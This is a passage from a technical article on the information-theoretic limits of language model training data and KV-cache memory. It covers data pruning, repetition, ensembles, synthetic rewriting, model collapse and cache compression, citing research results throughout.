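- The facts are arbitrary, so the model can't work out some of them from others.
- The model knows none of them at the start and cannot look them up.
- All the surprise in the text comes from facts and none from the choice of words.
- The text is ordinary prose. A language model's loss on such text gives roughly 3 to 4 bits per token, but a reader who knew fewer facts would find more surprises in it.

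The counting argument is a theorem, but the figure of 3 bits is an estimate. A bound that holds for any text must use the most information a token can carry. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used has 100,278 different tokens, so each can carry at most 16.6 bits. That lowers the minimum to about 840 million tokens, but only a text that looked like random noise could reach it.

Readable text needs more than 5 billion tokens to hold 14 billion bits of facts, because much of its information is in the wording. The invented biography that Allen-Zhu and Li print as an example contains 0.88 bits of facts per word. At that density, 14 billion bits take up 16 billion words, or about 21 billion tokens, assuming 1.3 tokens per word.

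Developers train models on far more text than this minimum. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times the minimum of 5 billion. The ratio is even higher for some smaller models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning is Forgetting* that SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on 11 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, it could hold 3.4 billion bits of facts, which 1.1 billion tokens could supply, so it was trained on about 10,000 times the minimum.

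For facts, the theorem therefore leaves room to reduce training data by a factor of about 1,000. Most of this gap arises because models need to see each fact many times. If a network needs about 1,000 exposures to store a fact efficiently, a text of 5 billion tokens that states each fact once becomes 5 trillion tokens of training. Training sets are also larger because developers want models to learn languages and skills, and because web text repeats famous facts far more often than obscure ones. The bound allows the learner unlimited computation, so it does not show that any practical method could learn from 5 billion tokens.

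### Can generated text add anything?

If real text runs short, developers can train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have generated. A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule out any benefit from this. Let W be some fact about the world, X a text that contains evidence about it, and Y anything produced from X without further access to W. Then

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X),

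where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose a document shows only that someone was born in one of three months. This narrows twelve possibilities to three, which is worth 2 bits. No summary, translation or quiz made from the document can reveal more than 2 bits about the month of birth.

A model that learned only from real text generates new text using only what it learned and some random numbers. By the inequality, its output contains no more information about the world than the original text did, so synthetic data appears to add nothing.

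The argument is correct for arbitrary facts. If no document gives the year a museum opened, rewriting the documents won't supply it. The inequality doesn't apply if the new text draws on another source, such as an experiment or a correction from someone who knows the answer.

But the same argument would imply that nobody can learn anything from practice or calculation. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, without any human games. A short program can specify the rules and the training method, and the rest comes from computation and random numbers. By Shannon's measure, the games contained no information about good chess that was not already in the rules. Yet the trained network stored megabytes of information that nobody could have written down from the rules alone. Under mutual information, everything that follows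 from X counts as already known, however much computation it takes to work it out.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer with limited computation. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P with the smallest total of

length of P + average of log2(1/P(X)),

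where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data. The total is a description length. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the average in the second part is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the patterns that the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

A million fair coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives heads and tails equal chances. A string that repeats "01" has little of either. A good pseudorandom generator might stretch a 256-bit random seed into a million bits. The output's true entropy is at most 256 bits, but an observer who can't find the seed has to treat it like a million coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove a version of this under the standard assumption that secure generators exist. Computation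 can therefore increase the information that a limited observer measures in data, though here the extra information is useless.

It can also create useful structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so it takes 8 bits to specify, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues took a row of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. They used 100 million tokens for each of three rules.

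Under rule 15, the pattern was so simple that the models soon predicted it perfectly, and the data had little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30, the loss never improved, because the models could find no pattern in the results. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training as the models learned more of the structure. All three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, but only rule 54 produced data that the models could learn a lot from.

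The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first is harder for the model, because it then has to work out the moves from the position, whereas the position follows easily from the moves. This harder order had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it were better at judging who was ahead, but no better at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

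For ordinary scaling laws, the epiplexity of a text can be estimated from the curve of loss during training. The estimate is the area between the curve and the final loss, which is roughly the number of bits by which training improved the predictions. With a model of unlimited size, this comes to

β/(1 − β) × (B/D^β) × D.

In the example at the start of this section, β is 0.3 and B/D^β is 0.2 nats after a trillion tokens. This gives an estimate of about 124 billion bits, or 0.12 bits per token, while 2.7 bits of surprise per token remain. The total grows in proportion to D^(1−β), so a model learns only about five times as much from ten times as much text.

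The estimate is crude, and Finzi and colleagues found that it is usually several times higher than a more rigorous one that requires much more computation. Both rely on neural networks, since nobody can search through all possible programs. The theory also doesn't guarantee much structure yet. Finzi and colleagues prove only that the epiplexity of some kinds of data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is far slower than the growth they estimate for real text.

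High epiplexity also does not mean that a large model is necessary. In another experiment with rule 54, models with small computing budgets learned increasingly complicated shortcuts. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the steps one by one did better with a much shorter description. A shorter program may also exist for language, but it might take far too long to run.

Epiplexity therefore explains how synthetic data can teach a model something without violating the data-processing inequality. It doesn't give a limit on how much synthetic data can help, and Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a particular task. Learning arbitrary facts still takes the same minimum amount of text, because no computation can recover a fact that the data doesn't determine.

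### Training as lossy compression

A model has to discard most of its training text, so it matters which parts it keeps. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares training to saving a photograph as a JPEG, which might shrink it from 25 megabytes to 3 by leaving out detail that people hardly notice. A language model should leave out whatever does not help it predict the text that follows.

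The information bottleneck makes this idea precise. Let X be the text so far, Y the text that follows, and Z the model's representation, the lists of numbers it computes from X. Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) the complexity of the representation and I(Y;Z) its expressivity. Recording whether a writer used "began" or "started" raises complexity but not expressivity if the choice makes no difference to what comes next. An optimal representation has the lowest complexity possible for its expressivity.

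Conklin and colleagues measured both quantities for the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published copies saved during training. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, expressivity first rose, and then the representations became more compressed and slowly approached the bound. The model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but drifted away from the bound afterward. Many other open models also ended up near the bound. Across 47 models, the ratio of expressivity to complexity had a correlation of 0.52 with average test scores, though it did not predict how well models follow instructions.

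How close the models appear to the bound depends heavily on the method. Conklin and colleagues could calculate the true bound only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they substituted the straight line where expressivity equals complexity. The data-processing inequality guarantees that no representation lies above this line when X is all the preceding text. The true bound may be lower, in which case the models are even closer to optimal than they appear.

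Other approximations could make the models look better than they are. Conklin and colleagues could not measure information about whole passages, so they used only the last one to four tokens before each point and the same number after it. But a representation also contains information from further back. If an early sentence shows that an article is about cricket, that information helps the model predict the next word and raises the measured expressivity, but it may add nothing to the measured complexity. With such short contexts, a model could in principle cross the line even with no measurement error.

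Small samples have a similar effect. The measurements used 10,000 passages of at most 512 tokens, in which many four-token sequences appear only once. If every sequence appeared only once, the method would give nearly equal expressivity and complexity for any network, even an untrained one. Some of the four-token estimates cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise from rare sequences. They consider the estimates for up to three tokens reliable. The two phases of training also appeared with other texts and a different setting of the method. The change during training is therefore better supported than the claim that models end up close to optimal.

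Even a model on the bound might have much more to learn from its training text. A representation that kept only one bit would be on the bound if that bit helped to predict what came next. Conklin and colleagues measured complexity for single tokens in open models on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest value they found was 0.15. They estimate that the bound continues to about 0.7, where a representation would contain everything in one token that helps to predict the next.

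## How far training data can be reduced or reused

Counting bits suggests that a model could learn its facts from about a thousandth of the text that developers now use, but practical methods save much less. Developers can choose better text, train on the same text several times, or add text that a model has generated. Most of these methods reduce the data needed by using more computation. One reason to do this is that the computation used for training grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

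### Choosing better text

Under the standard scaling law, halving the loss that comes from too little data takes roughly ten times as much text. Sorscher and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that careful pruning of the training data could improve on this rate. Suppose a learner has to find the boundary between two classes on a line and sees 1,000 labelled points. It would do equally well with only the closest point on each side of the boundary.

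Sorscher and colleagues calculated that a simple network's error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, provided that the difficulty of each example is measured accurately and the fraction kept shrinks as the collection grows. Someone still has to collect and score every example, including those later discarded. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, most measures of difficulty worked poorly, and the researchers' new measure let them discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

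Marion and colleagues (2023) tested pruning on web text in *When Less Is More*. They scored documents by perplexity under a language model and found that training on the middle 30% gave better results than training on everything. Keeping the highest-perplexity documents worked less well, presumably because many of them are garbled.

Classifiers that recognise useful pages have saved more training data. Penedo and colleagues (2024) used one to select FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text, from 15 trillion tokens of web text. Models trained on it needed about a tenth as many tokens as models trained on two older collections to reach the same score on MMLU. MMLU resembles a school exam, so the saving is probably smaller for other abilities. The gain is large but isn't evidence of the exponential improvement that Sorscher and colleagues described.

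Strict selection also leaves less text. A developer who keeps a tenth of 15 trillion tokens and still wants to train on 15 trillion has to use each one ten times. For models that match images with captions, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that the best filter becomes less strict as the computing budget grows, because good examples lose value with repetition. Filtering doesn't seem to let developers repeat text more times, either. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) reran their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered dataset, and the models began to overfit after about as many repetitions as on ordinary web text.

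### Why dataset distillation works better for images

Dataset distillation replaces real examples with a few artificial ones. It starts with random images, trains a network on them, measures the network's error on the real data and adjusts the pixels to reduce that error. After many rounds, the images are very effective training data, though they may not resemble recognizable objects.

*Dataset Distillation* (Wang et al., 2018) reduced 60,000 images of handwritten digits to ten. A network trained on these ten images recognised about 94% of new digits, compared with 99% after training on the full set. But accuracy dropped considerably for networks with different starting weights. Harder images compress less well. In 2022, Cazenavette and colleagues reduced 50,000 small colour photographs to 500, and accuracy fell from about 85% to 72%.

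These savings have not carried over to training language models from scratch. A program can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, but it can't adjust words that way. It can adjust the lists of numbers that represent words inside a particular model, but the result is not readable text and may not work for other models. An image also has more room for information than text does. A digit image with 784 pixels, stored at 32 bits each, can carry about 25,000 bits, as much as 1,500 tokens could carry at their theoretical maximum.

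A digit classifier has to tell ten shapes apart, while a large language model may store billions of bits of arbitrary facts, and its training text must contain at least that many bits. Most research on distilling text has therefore dealt with classification or with adapting a pretrained language model.

### When repetition starts to hurt

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as the same number of fresh tokens. They calculated the effective number of tokens as

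U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text. The total can never exceed 16 times the original text, however often the model sees it.

In this formula, repetition eventually stops helping but never does harm. Real models eventually overfit, meaning they learn accidental details of the training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere, and their loss on new text rises. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues knew this but excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that too much repetition raises the loss, both in ordinary training and when developers adapt an existing model.

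Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the standard scaling law. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U,

where P is a constant that measures the tendency to overfit. Suppose the third term is 0.4 nats after one pass, β is 0.3, and each repetition adds a penalty of 0.01. The two terms add up to 0.40 after one pass, 0.29 after four, 0.28 after seven and 0.32 after sixteen, so the best choice is about seven passes. A model twice as large has twice the penalty and does best with about four.

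Lovelace and colleagues fitted a more flexible formula for training on repeated data, using hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes over the data. Their formula gives larger models and fewer passes than earlier ones do. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, it gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which reached a perplexity of 17.7. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, which reached 19.3.

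*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) likewise concludes that a fixed collection of text limits how large a model can usefully be and how many passes over the text are useful. But these limits depend on the training method. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the constant P fell by about 70%.

### A fixed text and unlimited computation

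Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest loss a model can reach with a fixed set of training text and unlimited computation. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay, the best model had a loss of 3.75 nats per token, and the largest model did worse than one less than half its size.

They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Loss now fell steadily with size, following

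3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions of parameters. The estimated limit for a single model is therefore 3.43.

Kim and colleagues did better with an ensemble, averaging the predictions of several models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training text. Such models make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out in the average. As models were added, the loss approached a limit, and the excess over that limit fell roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of models. A few models are therefore enough to estimate the limit. For example, if one model has a loss of 3.57 and a pair has 3.455, the second model has removed half the excess, or 0.115. The full excess was therefore 0.23, and the limit is 3.34.

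That is the limit Kim and colleagues estimated for ensembles of models with 300 million parameters. It fell to 3.27 when they trained each model for longer with less weight decay, which made the individual models worse but probably more varied. They then estimated the limit for four model sizes, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it to infinitely large models, which gave a limit of 3.17.

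The researchers estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. This figure is extrapolated from other extrapolations, and the last curve has three constants fitted to only four points. However, an ensemble they did train, made up of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard method. In experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the estimated limit stayed above a factor of 5. Frontier developers use thousands of times more text than that, and nobody has tested whether the factor holds at that scale.

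An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, but distillation avoids most of the extra compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight and trained a single model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original. The single model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

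The approach also worked for further training of an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison gives the ensemble an advantage, because Kim and colleagues tuned the settings for the 4 billion tokens but kept the original settings for the full collection.

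### What the saved data costs

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build an ensemble with less training. The method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during one training run and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each copy also learns from the previous one through distillation, and a small set of held-out text is used to set each copy's weight in the final prediction. With 100 million tokens and a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the method matched an ordinary ensemble after 56 passes over the data instead of 256.

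The table compares the computation for three ensembles with what the same computation could do if text were plentiful. The last two columns are rough estimates that assume the standard 6 FLOP per parameter per token and, for the fresh text, the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They leave out the computation needed to run the teacher in distillation.

| Ensemble | Unique tokens | Data efficiency | Training computation (FLOP) | Fresh tokens for the same computation |
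|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, five models, about 16 passes each | 200 million | 3.75× | 1.3 × 10^20 | 21 billion |
| Mandal and colleagues, 256 passes | 100 million | 12× | 2.8 × 10^20 | 30 billion |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 100 million | 12.9× | 1.0 × 10^21 | 59 billion |

Mandal and colleagues measured data efficiency against a different baseline, so their figures can't be compared with the other group's. In their results, almost four times as many passes over the data raised efficiency only from 12 to 12.9. A developer who could get fresh text would be much better off buying it.

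*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) calculates when an ensemble becomes worthwhile. With 100 million tokens and fixed settings, loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP and then rose with more compute. Tuning the settings for each model size and using ensembles lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and to below 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP. Tuning without ensembles delayed the rise but did not prevent it.

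By their rule of thumb, an ensemble of two models beats a single model when training computation exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of unique training tokens. For 15 trillion unique tokens, the threshold is 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 2,000 times the computation needed to train a model of the usual size for that much text in a single pass. If training computation grew fourfold a year, closing that gap would take between five and six years. This is a very long extrapolation, because the rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, but it suggests that ensembles will take longer to become worthwhile for frontier models than the small experiments might imply.

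Changes to the network can reduce the computation needed to train on repeated data. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens and applied the same block of layers several times to each token. This makes the network deeper without adding parameters, which reduces overfitting. The resulting model used 2.2 times less computation than a carefully tuned standard transformer to match its best loss.

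### Rewriting the training text

A developer can have a language model rewrite a document instead of repeating it word for word in the training data. Rewriting can make the document's facts easier to learn, but it can add only facts the rewriter already knows. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, for example, could answer questions about a person only after training on differently worded versions of that person's biography.

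Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured the benefit of adding rewritten documents to 200 million tokens of web text. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, then trained a model with 300 million parameters on the originals and the rewrites. Its loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text. The improvement levelled off at around 32 rewrites per document.

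Joining all versions of a document into one long document raised the factor to 1.64. The best method reached 1.80 by splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next. With these longer documents, the model could train for about five times as many steps before it overfitted.

The simple rewrites total about 3.7 billion generated tokens and replace 96 million real ones, or roughly 39 generated tokens for each real token saved. Generating them takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, ten times the computation needed to train the small model on the original text for 16 passes. The rewriting model was also trained on trillions of tokens that the small model never saw, so some of the saving may come from that data.

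Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues greatly reduced this problem in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026). They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite the same text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the rewrites. The only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, which they used to train the rewriter to follow the instructions. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the mixture gave a lower loss on general text than the best run on the original text alone. On question answering, however, the 3-billion-parameter model did better without rewrites at small budgets.

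Roberts and colleagues included the computation for rewriting in these budgets. Reading and rewriting a token takes about 4 FLOP per parameter of the rewriter, in addition to the 6 FLOP per parameter of the trained model needed to train on it. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. Rewriting therefore becomes more useful as computation grows relative to the available text.

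A model trained partly on rewritten text can also outperform the separate model that rewrote it. According to Roberts and colleagues, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) had projected that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. But a model with 22 billion parameters, trained on 32% rewrites, averaged 0.98 bits per byte across 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.06 for a similar model trained without rewrites (lower is better). It beat the much smaller rewriter on ten of the 16. About a third of the average gain came from program code, and the rewriter had been trained on far more code than the original collection contained. On Wikipedia text, the improvement was only about 1%. The large average gain therefore came partly from knowledge in the rewriter's own training data.

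### When generated text makes models worse

Training on model output can also degrade a model. Suppose a word makes up 1% of a text, and a model generates a sample of 100 words with the right probabilities. The sample will lack the word 37% of the time. A new model that learns only from a sample without the word will never use it, and later models trained only on that model's output can't recover it. Rare words and unusual facts disappear first, while errors accumulate.

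In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output, and the models got worse. Keeping 10% of the original text in each generation's training data greatly reduced the decline.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) examines what happens when developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, the paper proves that the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of model generations when each new data set replaces the last. When the data accumulate, that error never exceeds 1.64 times its original value. Experiments with language models showed the same difference.

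The successful methods keep the real text. Kim and colleagues trained a model on the original text plus the output of an earlier model of the same size, and the new model was clearly better than the earlier one. Roberts and colleagues cite a study of over a thousand models by Kang and colleagues, in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text and rephrased text alone was worse than natural text. The danger is therefore greatest when developers repeatedly train on unfiltered output and lose access to the original text. Nobody knows how well the bound for linear regression describes a large language model. Original text could also become harder to identify as the web fills up with unlabelled generated text.

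### A child's hundred million words

A child hears on the order of 100 million words while growing up. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 100,000 times as many words. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual research competition, participants train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track.

In the first round, in 2023, the winning models scored higher on the organisers' tests, which emphasise grammar, than models trained on trillions of words. The winner of the 2024 round, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time, but scored about 58% on a test of basic knowledge of the world, where guessing gives 50%. With current methods, a hundred million words therefore seem to be enough to learn much of grammar but not basic knowledge of the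 world.

In their report on the 2024 round, Hu, Mueller and colleagues found a strong relationship between training computation and average score. Participants' data efficiency came partly from extra passes over the text, and the 2025 rules limited training to ten passes. Mandal and colleagues trained ensembles with many more passes over 100 million tokens, about as much text as a child hears. After 960 passes, the ensembles answered 49% of a set of easy science questions correctly, where guessing gives about 25%.

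Some researchers object that counting words understates how much information a child learns from. Children also see, touch and move things, and people respond to what they say. Evolution has also shaped the brain that does the learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it can carry up to 6 billion bits. A hundred million words contain perhaps 300 to 500 million bits at the rates measured for English. Only part of the genome affects the brain, but even a small part could specify a much better starting point than the random weights a model starts with.

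The other senses may matter less for grammar than for knowledge of the world. Children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be essential to language. In the 2024 BabyLM round, no entry that combined images with text beat the organisers' baselines, though this may only mean that current methods use images poorly. Children can master language from 100 million words, but they do so with a human brain and a human childhood, so their success doesn't show that a network with random starting weights could learn it from the words alone.

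## How much memory a long context needs

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer turns the token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the query by the key of every earlier token to get a score for each, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. If one token scores 5 and another scores 0, the first gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of the second.

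The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which do this calculation side by side with their own keys and values. For each token, the cache takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per key × bytes per number,

where the 2 counts the key and the value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per key and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. At 3 bits per number, a million tokens would take about 61 gigabytes.

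These are the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, whose 16-bit weights take up about 140 gigabytes. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) write in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of ways to save memory, that the cache outgrows the weights at a hundred thousand tokens. In this example, a hundred thousand tokens take 33 gigabytes, so the cache would outgrow the weights only with five or more such conversations at once. All users share the weights, but each needs a separate cache, so cache memory often limits how many users a server can handle.

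### Why the cache has to grow

In *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, Haris and Onak (2025) prove that no algorithm can compute attention accurately for every input if its memory grows more slowly than the context. They start from a known result about a game called INDEX. Alice has a string of N bits, and Bob has the number of one position in it. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his number, and Bob must then name the bit at that position.

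Bob could ask about any position, so the message must contain information about all of them. Suppose the bits are random and he must be right 90% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of error leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, the same as the biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. So the message must carry at least 0.531 bits about each position, or 0.531 × N bits in total.

A small cache would let Alice send a shorter message. Let n be the number of tokens and d the number of entries in each key and value, and suppose Alice's string has n × d bits.

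1. Alice and Bob agree in advance on n keys that point in nearly perpendicular directions. Any key multiplied by itself gives at least 0.9, and two different keys give at most 0.1. Such keys exist if d is at least a certain multiple of log n.
2. Alice writes her string as a table with n rows of d bits. She feeds the attention algorithm n tokens, using the agreed keys as their keys and the rows of the table as their values.
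3. She sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory.
4. Bob wants a bit in row i. He continues the algorithm from where Alice stopped and enters a query equal to key i multiplied by 2.5 × ln n.
5. With 1,000 tokens, the multiplier is 17.3. Row i scores at least 15.5 and every other row at most 1.7, so row i gets at least 99.9% of the weight.
6. The output is almost exactly row i, and Bob reads off the bit he wants.

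The memory serves as Alice's message, so its size in bits must be at least proportional to n × d. This bound also holds for approximate answers. Even if every number in the output is off by up to half its value, a 1 comes out as at least 0.4995 and a 0 as at most 0.0015, so the two remain distinguishable.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers the worst case, in which the values can be anything and the keys let attention single out any token. Every number in the output must be within a fixed percentage of the correct value at least 90% of the time. Unlimited computation would not reduce the memory needed, because the proof depends only on how much information must be stored.

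The proof works as long as each key matches itself clearly better than it matches the others. The keys don't need to be nearly perpendicular, which would take far more than 128 numbers per key for a million keys. A standard probability argument shows that a million keys of 128 numbers can each score 1 with themselves and at most 0.66 with any other, so attention heads of ordinary size are large enough for the worst case. The separate directions run out only when d is smaller than about log n, and memory proportional to d × e^d is then enough for a context of any length.

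Attention in real models is often sparse: a few tokens get nearly all the weight. Sparsity alone doesn't reduce the memory needed, because Bob's query in the proof also puts nearly all its weight on one token. Haris and Onak point out that saving memory requires knowing in advance where the important tokens will be. For example, a model that attends only to the last W tokens needs memory proportional to W.

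The theorem also doesn't rule out a cache 60 times smaller than today's. It requires about half a bit for each number in the values, whereas a 16-bit cache uses 32 bits, 16 for that number and 16 for the matching number in the key. The smaller cache would still have to grow with the context.

### Attention that blends and attention that retrieves

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention*, relax the accuracy requirement and limit how sharply attention can focus. They measure the error of the output as a whole, so small individual numbers can be badly wrong, and they allow no key or query to be longer than r. The highest possible score is then r². When r² is not much smaller than ln n, their algorithm needs memory of about

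e^(r²) / ε,

where ε is the permitted error and the formula leaves out smaller factors. The algorithm groups similar keys and keeps a representative subset of each group. For moderately sharp attention, Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better, apart from storing everything.

If r² is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 1,500 units of memory, even for a million tokens. But suppose a query has to find one token among a million unrelated ones, each with a score near 0. The right token must outweigh all the others combined, so e^(r²) must exceed a million. The formula then gives more than a million units, so no memory is saved. Attention is therefore much easier to compress when it blends many tokens than when it retrieves a single one.

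These bounds assume the text is fixed in advance. A model that writes a long answer also reads its own output, so an error in the cache can change what it writes and therefore what it has to store next. Chen and colleagues leave this case open.

### The price of not knowing the question

Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, study how accurately any method can replace the cache with K weighted tokens. The simplest method keeps a random sample, and its average squared error falls in proportion to 1/K. They prove that once attention can single out individual tokens, no method without information about future queries can guarantee improving on this error by more than a constant factor. The proof uses contexts with only 2K tokens, so the limit applies even when halving the cache. For the same contexts, a method that knew the queries would make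 no error.

Suppose a document lists 1,000 ten-digit phone numbers. If the user's question is known in advance, a program can store only the number it needs, which takes 33 bits. Otherwise it has to store about 33,000 bits or fail on some questions. Colaco and Lahjouji say that the extra memory needed when the question is unknown equals the entropy of the question, which is only 10 bits here. For a list of unrelated facts, that is far too low, as the INDEX result shows.

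In practice, a program can often partly predict what will come. If the question is at the end of the prompt, the program can read it before choosing what to delete, but a second question may need something it has already deleted.

Haverbeck and colleagues tested their ideas with Qwen3-32B on the longest documents in LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test, reducing the cache from 130,944 tokens to 6,152. The model answered 37.0% of the questions correctly with the full cache and 34.3% with random sampling, a difference of three questions out of 108. Guessing would give about 25%. Their method, which groups similar tokens, matched the full cache, and three older methods scored between 32.4% and 35.2%. The results are compatible with the theory, but they can't show which method is best or how much accuracy is lost to compression.

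### Deleting tokens

Eviction methods delete tokens from the cache. StreamingLLM keeps the most recent tokens and the first few, which tend to attract attention regardless of their content. Others, such as SnapKV and TOVA, use attention scores to estimate which tokens will matter later.

*KVDiagnosis* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods of compressing the cache of Qwen3-8B on 2,600 prompts. Most of the prompts require the model to find or track items in 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of text, and the rest are questions about research papers and Wikipedia articles. The table shows some of the average scores, along with nominal savings that leave out overheads.

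| Method | Saving in memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | none | 90.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 4× | 89.3 |
| AdaKV (eviction) | 4× | 80.0 |
| TOVA (eviction) | 4× | 79.1 |
| ChunkKV (eviction in chunks) | 4× | 54.8 |
| StreamingLLM (eviction) | 4× | 33.3 |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 8× | 14.6 |

For the same nominal memory saving, rounding to 4 bits lowered the score by less than a point, while the best eviction method lowered it by ten. Rounding keeps an approximate copy of every token, while eviction removes some tokens entirely. In 63% of the 12,520 failures that Qiu and colleagues recorded, the cache had lost a substantial part of the passage containing the answer. StreamingLLM failed mostly at finding hidden items, whether alone or among similar ones. ChunkKV failed mostly at finding an item among similar ones and at tracking variables.

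Average scores can hide such losses. SnapKV and TOVA averaged 84.8 and 85.7 across three levels of compression but mostly failed on different prompts. Even at the mildest settings, four methods averaged within 0.3 points of the full cache but turned 0.8% to 2.0% of correct answers into wrong ones.

Sometimes the evidence was still in the cache but the model gave it too little attention. In 96 such failures, Qiu and colleagues multiplied the attention to the relevant tokens by four before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. This fixed 28 of them, while boosting the same number of irrelevant tokens fixed 6. A better way of reading a compressed cache might therefore recover some of the loss without using more memory.

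### Rounding the keys and values

The collapse at 2 bits depends on the rounding method. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google, first applies a random rotation to each key and value, much as rotated GPTQ does for weights. Each number then roughly follows a bell curve, whatever the original list was, so the same set of permitted values suits every token and the program can round each token's keys and values as they arrive.

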